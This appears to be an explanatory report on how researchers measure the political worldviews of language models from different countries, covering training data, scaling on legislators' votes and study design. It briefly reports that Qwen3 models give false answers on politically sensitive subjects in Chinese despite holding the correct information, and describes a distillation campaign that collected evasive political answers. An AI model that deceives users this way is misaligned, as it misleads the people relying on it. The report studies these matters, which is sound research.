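# Measuring the political and economic worldviews of language models from different countries

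## What it means to measure a language model's worldview

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and people ask them political questions, such as who is to blame for a war, whether rents need a cap, or what to think of a president. Different models give different answers, and "worldview" is a loose word for the overall pattern in a model's answers. Researchers measure these patterns with tools that political scientists built to study legislators, parties and voters. Companies in the United States, China, France, Russia and elsewhere develop models, so much of this research is about whether a model's origin, meaning the country where its developer is based, is reflected in the politics of its answers.

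### How a model comes to give political answers

Developers make a model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they run an enormous collection of books, news articles, code, forum arguments and other documents through a program and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting base model to an author with a large cast of characters. The model can continue the start of a Barack Obama speech in his manner or write the next reply in a forum quarrel. It will also continue a socialist pamphlet or a nationalist one, depending on which it is given.

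Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's numbers again, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. They usually start with example answers for the model to imitate, then move to preference pairs, in which one answer is better than the other. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, but it comes later and works directly on the replies that users see. For OLMo 3, whose developers published its training data, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes of text for the main pre-training stage, against 3 gigabytes of example answers and 810 megabytes of preference pairs.

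Politics can enter at either phase, first through text that nobody at the company wrote. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which suggests that most of the wording had spread by copying. A government that controls its own press can therefore affect a foreign model without having power over its developer, and possibly without meaning to. China is the best-documented case, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media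 from 136 countries in pre-training collections.

Developers also choose which training text to keep. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic because, they argued, Russian law suppresses one side of certain subjects and leaves only the official view on the web. This is a defensible decision about data quality, but it is also a political one, made before the model answers any questions.

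The company's wishes have more influence in post-training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company writes down character traits and rewards replies that fit them. One trait is to try to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The company also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation on the company's website. Changing a system prompt requires no retraining, so a developer can quickly change how a model discusses politics, though the effects aren't always intended. Waight and colleagues note that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

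Governments can directly influence what a model says about politics. State content rules are the laws, standards and official reviews that govern what a model may say on political subjects, and developers must follow them whatever the training text contains. Governments can also influence models less coercively, through what they buy. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A company that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone.

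### Expressed positions

Researchers can observe a model's expressed position, which is the political stance its answers show under stated conditions, whatever lies behind those answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, defend this behavioural definition by analogy with legislators. Political scientists cannot observe a legislator's beliefs directly either, so they use roll-call votes, in which each member's choice is public. They arrange the votes in a table with a row for each legislator and a column for each bill. Members who often vote together end up close to each other on a scale, and members who rarely vote together end up far apart. A member's place on that scale is called an ideal point. It is good enough for most purposes, although two senators with the same voting record get the same ideal point even if one votes for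 tax cuts out of conviction and the other to please donors.

Language models can be compared to people only up to a point. Aldahoul and colleagues note that people are under some pressure to be consistent, because contradictions are uncomfortable, parties expect loyalty, and voters remember. Language models face none of these pressures. A legislator also votes once on a bill, while a researcher can put the same bill to a model a thousand times, in several languages, and instruct it to answer as a member of Congress or as an ordinary voter. The answers may change with the instruction. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of response patterns, one for each set of conditions, rather than a single hidden ideology. A statement such as "this model is on the left" is therefore incomplete without the model's version, the language, the role and the form of the question.

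Ceron and colleagues show how such answers become a number. They used 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires, the sets of policy questions that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. Each statement went to the model in 6 wordings, with 12 different instructions and 30 repetitions, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

Stance(*p*, *m*) = (1 / |*J*|) × Σ *a*(*p*, *j*) × *r*(*m*, *j*)

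where *J* is the set of statements bearing on the policy that the model answered, and the sum runs over every statement *j* in it. The response *r* lies between −1 for disagreement and 1 for agreement. The factor *a* is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it.

Suppose the policy is a larger welfare state and there are only two statements. The model agrees with free childcare in 90% of its answers and disagrees in 10%, so *r* is 0.8. Agreement supports the policy, so *a* is 1 and the product is 0.8. The model always disagrees with a cut in unemployment benefit, so *r* is −1. Agreement would oppose the policy, so *a* is also −1 and the product is 1. The stance is the average of the two products, 0.9. A stance near 0 is harder to interpret because it can come from answers that flip between repetitions or from firm answers to different statements that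 cancel out. A researcher needs the answers to the individual statements to know which.

### Why not say that a model believes something

A stance of 0.9 does not show that "the model believes in the welfare state", partly because it is unclear whose belief that would be. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the Assistant, a character whose lines the model writes. They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, as we discuss the motives of characters in a novel, but fraught to attribute beliefs to the model.

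There is also experimental evidence that training can change what a model says much more than what it internally represents as true. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from the American company Meta, to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score a statement as true or false. After training on 300 in-character answers per figure, the model identified itself as the figure 98% of the time. But the probe's scores for false claims that the figure would have accepted moved by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

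Some training has a larger effect on the model's internal representations. When the same researchers trained on narrow harmful examples that produce broad misbehaviour, probe scores for false statements excusing or denying historical atrocities moved by 0.28. Both kinds of training change what the model says, and its answers alone do not show how much else has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand and allow that their probes may be measuring something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

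Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a more political example. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites work by Casademunt and colleagues reporting that these models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, even though they still hold the correct information. It would be a mistake to call the false answers the models' beliefs, but they are still worth measuring because they are what Chinese-speaking users get.

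Asking a model about its own political views reveals little about its worldview. ChatGPT replies that it has none, but many studies have found a left-leaning pattern in its answers, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). A model also may not act on the positions it states. *Think Again!* (2025) gives the example of a model that states an anti-abortion position but may not reflect it in its advice to users.

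Many papers use the term "political bias" rather than "worldview". Aldahoul and colleagues avoid it because bias means a distance from some correct or neutral value, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. A model's expressed position can be measured without a neutral point, simply by comparing its answers with those of people or other models that have answered the same questions.

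### The dimensions of the scale

Most studies place the answers on two dimensions. The economic dimension runs from left (redistribution and public provision) to right (free markets and low taxes). The social dimension runs from liberal to traditional and covers issues such as family, crime, religion and immigration. Labels vary between instruments. On the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, lower scores mean further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social one, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists rate European parties, calls its social dimension GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting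 Records* (2026) uses the CHES dimensions to plot models and parties on one chart.

Both dimensions come from party competition in democracies. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) object that left-right tests leave out how power is organised and what makes it legitimate. A person can want high taxes and generous pensions under an elected parliament or under a single ruling party. Comparisons across countries therefore need a further dimension, the attitude to a particular state and its authority. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measure something close to this with 39 questions adapted from opinion surveys, such as whether the respondent approves of a named leader, which they ask about the leaders of 197 countries.

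Three real test items, with invented answers from two invented models, illustrate the difference. The economic and social statements appear in *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), a study of how arguments shift models' answers. The statement about a state comes from *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of American opinion on China.

| Dimension | Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
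| Economic | "Charity is better than social security as a means of helping the genuinely disadvantaged." | Disagree | Disagree |
| Social | "In criminal justice, punishment should be more important than rehabilitation." | Disagree | Disagree |
| Attitude to a state | "The Chinese political system is legitimate." | Agree | Disagree |

The models have the same position on a two-dimensional chart, left and liberal, so anyone who looked only at the chart would call them politically identical.

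Because the last statement names a state, it measures something different from a taste for authority in general, for which psychologists have their own scales. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models in English on such scales, with items like one calling for "a decent dose of law and order instead of more civil rights", and on more realistic tasks. Model origin did not predict how authoritarian the answers were, though only two of the models were Chinese.

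Results differ when the questions concern the Chinese state. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and counted the replies that framed the subject in line with the state's position. With English prompts, the rate was 7.1% for seven Chinese models and 1.6% for two others. The comparison group had only two models, and the tasks in the two studies differ. Even so, a researcher who wants to know how a model treats the Chinese government should ask about it directly rather than infer the answer from a general authoritarianism score.

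### Two rival claims

The creator claim is that a model's politics follow those of the people who made it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make this claim in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. Developers select the training text, decide which replies to reward and write the system prompt, and each choice can introduce a political view, on purpose or not. Developers also work under the laws and norms of a particular country, so models from different countries should differ, perhaps in ways that have little to do with left and right.

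The convergence claim is that models from all countries end up with similar positions. Barmettler (2026) tests it against the creator claim in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Developers everywhere train on much the same web text, and *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that this shared text matters more than differences in design. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) adds that the usual goals of post-training themselves carry a political lean, so developers who share those goals should produce models that give similar answers.

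Suppose all the models answer the same questions in the same language. If the creator claim is right, models from one country should resemble each other more than they resemble foreign models. If the convergence claim is right, models from different countries should differ no more than models from the same country. The two claims conflict only when they concern the same dimension. Chinese and American models could agree about social security and prisons but disagree about the legitimacy of Communist Party rule, and a study limited to the first two topics would find convergence.

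## Choosing the models and the conditions of the test

To find out whether Chinese and American models differ politically, a researcher has to choose models from each country and decide how to question them. These choices can determine the result, so the researcher should write them down before collecting any answers. Otherwise, the researcher could easily try several combinations and report only the one that shows a difference.

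### The conditions to fix

A product name is not enough to identify a model, because companies replace the model behind it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists one model as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20241022", a single dated release, and another as "GPT 4o", which could be any of several releases. When a provider gives no exact version, the dates of the queries help. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, queried their commercial models on 6 May 2026 and the others on 7 July, and report both dates because providers can update a model without announcing it. They saw no drift when they compared the commercial models' answers with later ones. A simple way to run the same check is to repeat twenty of the questions at the end of a study.

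Researchers can access a model in three main ways. Most people use the consumer app, which adds the company's system prompt, its filters and sometimes a web search. A programming interface lets the researcher's software send questions directly to the company's servers, usually without the app's system prompt but often with some filters. For some models, researchers can also download the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run the model on their own computers. The downloaded weights never change, and the model's answers don't pass through the company's filters.

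How researchers access a model affects which refusals they can see. Noels and colleagues asked models about 2,371 political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, canned texts that recur word for word, and refusals the model composes. They attribute the errors and canned texts to separate filtering software, and the composed refusals to post-training. Researchers who test downloaded weights will therefore miss the filtering, which matters a good deal for Chinese and Russian apps.

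Noels and colleagues also queried Google's Gemini twice, once with every adjustable safety filter off and once with the default filters, to imitate the app. Gemini refused far more often with the default filters. However, the first run used Gemini Exp 1114 and the second used Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, so some of the increase in refusals may come from the change of model.

The role a model is asked to play also needs to be held constant. Aldahoul and colleagues had models answer as a voter, a judge or a member of Congress. The Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative as a member of Congress and among the most liberal as a voter, though the questions also differed between these roles. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which kept the questions identical for all models but does not show how the Chinese models would have answered in Chinese.

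The last setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a next word other than the most likely one. Suppose a model at the usual temperature agrees with a rent cap in 55% of its answers and disagrees in 45%. Its average response, on the scale from −1 to 1, is 0.1. At temperature 0, the same model agrees almost every time and scores about 1. Temperature 0 is therefore fine for finding a model's most likely answer, but it makes a nearly undecided model look fully committed.

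It does not guarantee identical answers either. Aldahoul and colleagues used it and still checked repeated runs, which agreed closely (a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The access route can also limit how researchers measure this variation. Nguyen and Ahmad measured random variation by changing the seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 deterministically and recorded zero variation on all ten questions. They point out that this zero is a lower bound and does not show how consistent Claude's answers are for ordinary users.

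### Model origin as a variable

Researchers cannot change a developer's country and keep everything else the same to isolate the effect of a model's origin. Chinese and American models also differ in size, release date and the mix of languages in their training text, and any of these could produce a political difference.

If one country's sample has mostly small models, differences between countries may partly reflect model size. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire, and found that the larger models leaned most strongly towards left-wing parties.

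Nguyen and Ahmad's results show how much a comparison between countries can depend on which models are tested. They placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which positions countries by their answers to ten survey questions. On its axis from traditional to secular values, the five American models with usable answers scored between −1.72 and 2.11. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 3.77 in its smallest version, 3.96 in the middle one and −0.60 in the largest. A researcher who tested only the two smaller versions would conclude that Chinese models are far more secular than American ones, but the largest version scored within the American range.

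Statistical controls need a sample with enough variety, and most samples are too small. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) reports regressions of models' political orientation on region, release date and other features, with China and the Middle East merged into one region. In the comparison of left-leaning with centre-right models, the coefficient for Europe is 11.51 when the regression includes open-source status and 16.00 when it includes model size instead. Taken literally, these coefficients mean that being European multiplies the odds of a left-leaning result by about 100,000 in the first case and nearly nine million in the second. Estimates this large usually occur because some combination of characteristics is missing from the data, for example because the sample has no centre-right European models, and they can't be used to measure how much origin matters.

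A model's country label can be ambiguous. AceGPT has Saudi and Chinese developers and is meant for Arabic speakers, so Nguyen and Ahmad class it as Saudi-Chinese by origin and Middle Eastern by intended users. Researchers should state whether "country" refers to a model's origin or its intended users.

### Models built on other countries' models

Many national models start from a foreign one. Training a large model from nothing is expensive, so developers often take published weights and continue training them on text in their own language. The Chinese family Qwen is a common starting point:

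- In Thailand, ThaiLLM-8B is Qwen3-8B-Base with further training on 64 billion tokens (word fragments) of Thai, according to *Typhoon-S* (2026).
- In Singapore, the national programme built a version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen3-32B, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports. Alibaba had trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens, and the Southeast Asian text added for SEA-LION came to 100 billion, or less than 0.3% of that.
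- In Russia, T-pro 2.0 comes from the Moscow company T-Tech, which adapted Qwen3-32B. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) explains that Qwen3-235B rewrote all the assistant replies in an intermediate training stage, and that Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the candidate answers for most of the later examples.

T-pro is Russian by the usual definition, but its starting weights and most of its example answers are Chinese. If a researcher includes it in a Russian group and compares that group with a Chinese one, the two averages will probably move closer together, which will look like support for the convergence claim. Other Russian models have a different history, such as YandexGPT-5-Lite, which was fully pre-trained rather than adapted from an existing model.

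Models from the same family or developer can also be built on different companies' models. SEA-LION versions have been built on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Qwen, according to the *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a Singapore government page from IMDA. The British developer Locai Labs built L1-Large on Qwen and its successor on NVIDIA's Nemotron, an American model, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026).

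The best use of an adapted model is to compare it with its own base. Because the two share a starting point, this shows more clearly what the local developer changed than a comparison of national averages can. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for several Indian models, alongside foreign models of similar size. Sarvam-M came closest of the Indian models to India's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, but its French base, Mistral 3.1, was closer still, so the result is not evidence that Indian training moved the model toward Indian values.

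South Korea has an official standard for which models count as its own. Its science ministry requires developers in a national competition to train from newly initialised weights, and it disqualified Naver Cloud in January 2026 for not doing so, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports. The problem was the model's vision encoder, the component that processes images. Naver acknowledged taking it from Qwen, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. A borrowed vision encoder probably has little effect on answers to written political questions, so a researcher could reasonably keep such a model in the test. But a rule that covers only weights would miss distillation, which is training one model on another's answers.

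Distillation is harder to trace because developers don't always disclose it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspected student model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

where ℓ measures how improbable a model finds the teacher's text, averaged over its tokens. A high score means that the text became more predictable to the student between the two versions, as one would expect if its developer had trained it on that teacher's answers. The method picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for all seven models that developers had openly trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1. It failed completely when the researchers had only R1's final answers and not the reasoning that precedes them, which is a serious limit because many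 companies hide that reasoning.

For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ among the most likely teachers. Rawat and colleagues call such results preliminary because the method assumes that a model has only one teacher, and the candidates may have learned from each other.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably as training material. Anthropic competes with these companies and inferred the purpose from the requests. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese model learned some of its evasive political answers from an American one.

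### How many models

Suppose a researcher scores ten Chinese and ten American models on economic policy and compares the averages. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within each country. If the models are independent, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/10), or about 0.45σ. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of about 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

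smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.45σ ≈ 1.25σ

The researcher also has to estimate σ from only twenty models, which raises the smallest difference the test can reliably detect to about 1.3σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large would put the average model from one country beyond 90% of the models from the other. On the Inglehart-Welzel map's other axis, from survival to self-expression, Nguyen and Ahmad's American and Chinese models have a pooled standard deviation of about 1.6 units. A test with ten models per country could therefore reliably detect a difference of about 2.1 units, but the two countries' averages differ by 0.2.

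The models are not independent, though. Ten models from one country may come from only four labs, and models from one lab share training data, staff and methods. If *n* is the number of models, *m* the average number per lab and ρ the correlation between scores within a lab, the effective number of models is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 5.3

With about five effective models per country, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 2σ. More models from the same four labs would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7. Ten models from ten labs would be much better. Asking each model the same question a thousand times makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the effective number of models.

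The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and the available evidence is about something slightly different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture.

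Models from different labs resemble each other too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models are American, so we can't tell whether models from other countries resemble them as well. Anything common to every model in both countries cancels out when the researcher subtracts one country's average from the other's. The sample size needed depends on how much more alike models are within a lab than across labs in the same country, which a researcher should estimate from their own scores.

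Small samples also make it too easy to conclude wrongly that models from different countries have converged. If the averages for ten independent models from each of two countries differ by 0.5σ, the difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4σ to 1.4σ, so the two countries' averages could be nearly identical or far apart.

### A specification to copy

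Which models to include depends on the population the claim is about. T-pro should not count as an independent Russian model in a study of how developers' countries shape their models' politics, but it belongs in a study of what Russians read if enough of them use it. The numbers below are reasonable defaults.

| Decision | To compare developers in two countries | To compare what users in two countries read |
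|---|---|---|
| Population | General-purpose assistants released in the past 12 months | Assistant apps in use in each country this month |
| Models | One from each lab, at least ten labs per country if they exist, with similar sizes and dates | The most-used apps, weighted by number of users |
| Ancestry | Only models trained from new weights; list known teachers | Any; list base models |
| Access route | Programming interface for all, no system prompt, filter settings on record | Consumer app, new account, default settings |
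| Version | Exact identifier and query dates; repeat 20 questions at the end | App version and query dates; repeat 20 questions at the end |
| Role | None | None |
| Language | The same language for every model, then a second language as a check | The main language of each country |
| Randomness | Default temperature, 30 answers per question | App default, 30 new conversations per question |
| Unit of analysis | The lab | The app |
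| Claim it supports | "Assistants from labs in country A took position X more often than those from country B under these conditions." | "The main apps gave users in country A position X more often than users in country B." |

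## Scaling models on legislators' votes

For forty years, political scientists have used legislators' votes to estimate their positions on a scale. Researchers can ask a language model to vote on the same bills and place it on the same scale as senators. Whether the model's position is comparable to a senator's depends on some statistical choices, which are easier to judge from the formula.

### The ideal-point model

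Take a line that runs from left (negative numbers) to right (positive numbers), with a voter at position *x*. Passing a bill would produce an outcome at *y*, and rejecting it would leave things at *n*. Suppose a voter's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance from them. The voter's preference for passing the bill is then the loss at *n* minus the loss at *y*:

(*x* − *n*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*) × (*x* − (*y* + *n*)/2)

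The midpoint (*y* + *n*)/2 is the bill's cutpoint, *c*. A voter exactly there is indifferent, and voters on either side of it lean opposite ways. The factor 2(*y* − *n*) is the bill's discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the bill divides left from right. Votes also depend on things the line leaves out, such as a factory in the member's district, so the model adds random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution and *a* is in units of that noise, the probability of a yes vote is

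P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *c*)))

With a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a voter at 1 votes yes 88% of the time and a voter at −1 votes yes 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.2, as it might be for a bill naming a post office, the figures are 55% and 45%, so we learn almost nothing about a voter's position from the vote. A negative discrimination means the left favours the bill. This model is the two-parameter logistic model of item response theory (IRT), as *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) explains. In an exam, *x* would be a student's ability and *c* the difficulty of a question.

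Software estimates *x*, *a* and *c* without using the content of the bills. It searches for the values that make the whole table of votes most probable. A bill gets a large discrimination if it divides members the same way many other bills do. Researchers label the ends of the line "left" and "right" afterwards, based on which members are there.

Giving each member a single position on a line describes voting in the United States Congress very well. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, fitted such a model to the votes of the 2009–10 House of Representatives and got 98% of them right. The model did worse for members whose views don't follow the party pattern. It got 80.0% of votes right for Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed foreign wars, and 83.3% for Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights. Both men were consistent within each policy area, but a single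 position had to average over the areas. Gerrish and Blei therefore let a member's position shift with the subject of the bill. On a bill praising the volunteer programme AmeriCorps, the single-position model got 31 of 408 votes wrong, and the adjusted model got one wrong.

### How W-NOMINATE differs

W-NOMINATE, the standard method for Congress, also starts from distances between voters and outcomes. Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, describe it as probabilistic voting based on a spatial utility function. The difference is the shape of that function. W-NOMINATE gives an outcome at distance *d* the utility

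*U* = β × e^(−*w*²*d*²/2)

and the probability of a yes vote is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*U*(yes) − *U*(no)))). This utility is a bell curve, so it levels off at long distances, and a voter who is very far from both outcomes hardly cares which one wins. RDocumentation's *wnominate* page lists default values of 15 for β and 0.5 for *w*. With those values, a legislator at 0.5 who chooses between outcomes at 0.5 and −0.5 gets utilities of 15.0 and 13.2 and votes yes with a probability of 85%.

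The method normally estimates two dimensions and keeps every legislator inside a circle of radius 1. By default it also drops legislators with fewer than 20 votes and bills on which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the votes. Such near-unanimous votes provide little information about how legislators' positions differ.

### Why the scale needs anchors

The votes alone don't determine which end of the scale is the political right. If every position, cutpoint and discrimination changes sign, each vote has the same probability. The zero point and the unit are also arbitrary. For example, stretching the line and shrinking the discriminations to match leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the zero and the unit by assuming that positions follow a standard normal distribution. To fix the direction, they need an anchor, a respondent whose side they set in advance. In the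 W-NOMINATE software, the user names one legislator per dimension who belongs on the positive side.

An anchor should be a person who voted often and whose politics nobody disputes, rather than a model. Because the unit is arbitrary, a score of −0.5 on a scale of legislators has no relation to −0.5 on a scale of voters.

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the positive end of their second axis as conservative on civil rights, yet they report that most models are "well above the Republican distribution" on this axis and interpret them as liberal. These descriptions conflict, most likely because of a flipped axis or an error in the text. It would be wise to check the axis's direction in the data before citing their headline finding that models are liberal on civil rights.

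### Joint estimation or projection

Researchers can add models to the scale in two ways. In joint estimation, they put the models' votes in the same table as the legislators' and fit everything together. In projection, they fit the scale to the legislators' votes alone, keep the bills' cutpoints and discriminations fixed, and find the position that best explains each model's votes.

Estimating models and legislators together lets the models' votes change the scale on which the models are measured. Suppose 430 members of the House pass a bill unanimously. W-NOMINATE would drop the bill because the losing side has less than 2.5% of the votes. But if 42 models are added and 12 of them vote no, the losing side has 12 of 472 votes, or just over 2.5%, and the bill stays in. It then distinguishes only between models, because every member of the House voted the same way.

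This matters more when there are many models relative to the number of people. Forty models make no practical difference among 60,000 survey respondents, but they can easily dominate a court of nine. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted 40 models jointly with the 16 justices who served on the Supreme Court between 2006 and 2026. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, they had no votes by individual justices, so only the models' answers could determine how those cases divide left from right.

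Barmettler used projection, fitting a political space to the answers of 184 members of the Swiss parliament on 67 questions before placing 66 models in it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* also places models in a space that political parties define, using motions on which both the models and the parties have voted.

Projection is the better default for comparing models with politicians, because adding or removing a model doesn't move anyone else. But it assumes that a bill divides models the way it divides legislators, and it returns a position even when that assumption fails badly. Researchers should therefore report the share of each model's votes that its position predicts correctly. Ron Paul's 80% was already a warning sign, and a model at 60% has no meaningful position on the line.

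### Forty-three models as legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues have run the largest comparison of this kind. They asked 43 models three sets of questions, each with its own role. Each final analysis included slightly fewer models.

The legislative dataset contained 1,221 floor votes from the House and Senate since January 2007, on which 1,327 members had voted. It excluded committee and procedural votes because a model would need too much context to decide how to vote on them. The prompt began "Pretend that you are a member of the United States House of Representatives." It then described the bill and asked for Yay, Nay or Abstain. W-NOMINATE placed the members and models in two dimensions based on their votes.

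For the justices, the language model was prompted to rule on a described case as a Supreme Court judge, usually by answering Side A, Side B or Neither. A one-dimensional Bayesian IRT model placed everyone on a single scale, with Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal one.

The voter comparison used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The researchers told the model to pretend to be a voter and reply with a single word, usually Support or Oppose. Here they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers along which respondents differ most, and that sum accounted for 32% of the variation. They repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey.

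| Compared with | Among the furthest left | Among the furthest right | Where the models are as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Spread between the two parties |
| Justices | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini | All left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, some beyond Ketanji Brown Jackson |
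| Voters | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | All on the Democratic side |

On the voter scale, strong Republicans average about +4.2 and strong Democrats −3. The four most liberal models are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the three most conservative models are more liberal than the average woman in the survey and only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat. The models' liberal lean mostly persisted when the prompt was reworded, and Aldahoul and colleagues trace it to post-training.

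GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is at the conservative end on bills but at the liberal end on voter questions, while Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE shows the reverse. The reason is unclear from the study because the role, the questions and the scaling method all changed together. Asking the models about the same bills in both roles, as members of Congress and as voters, would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the questions.

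Missing answers are another possible cause in GLM's case. On government spending, 29 of the 39 models with issue scores have exactly the same score, −0.24, apparently because they gave the liberal answer every time. GLM's score is −1.23. Since no model could have given more liberal answers than those 29, the difference probably comes from how the scoring handled questions GLM didn't answer. GLM did often fail to give a usable answer when the researchers reworded the voter prompt.

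The order of the models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model origin. Aldahoul and colleagues name three models among the most conservative on bills. Two are Chinese and one is American, and one of the Chinese models is near the far left on voter questions.

### What a moderate average hides

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each model on each issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. The last row below is a simple average of the eight scores.

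| Issue (2022 survey) | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GLM 5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.90 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 1.92 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 1.26 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.84 | −0.61 |
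| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −1.23 |
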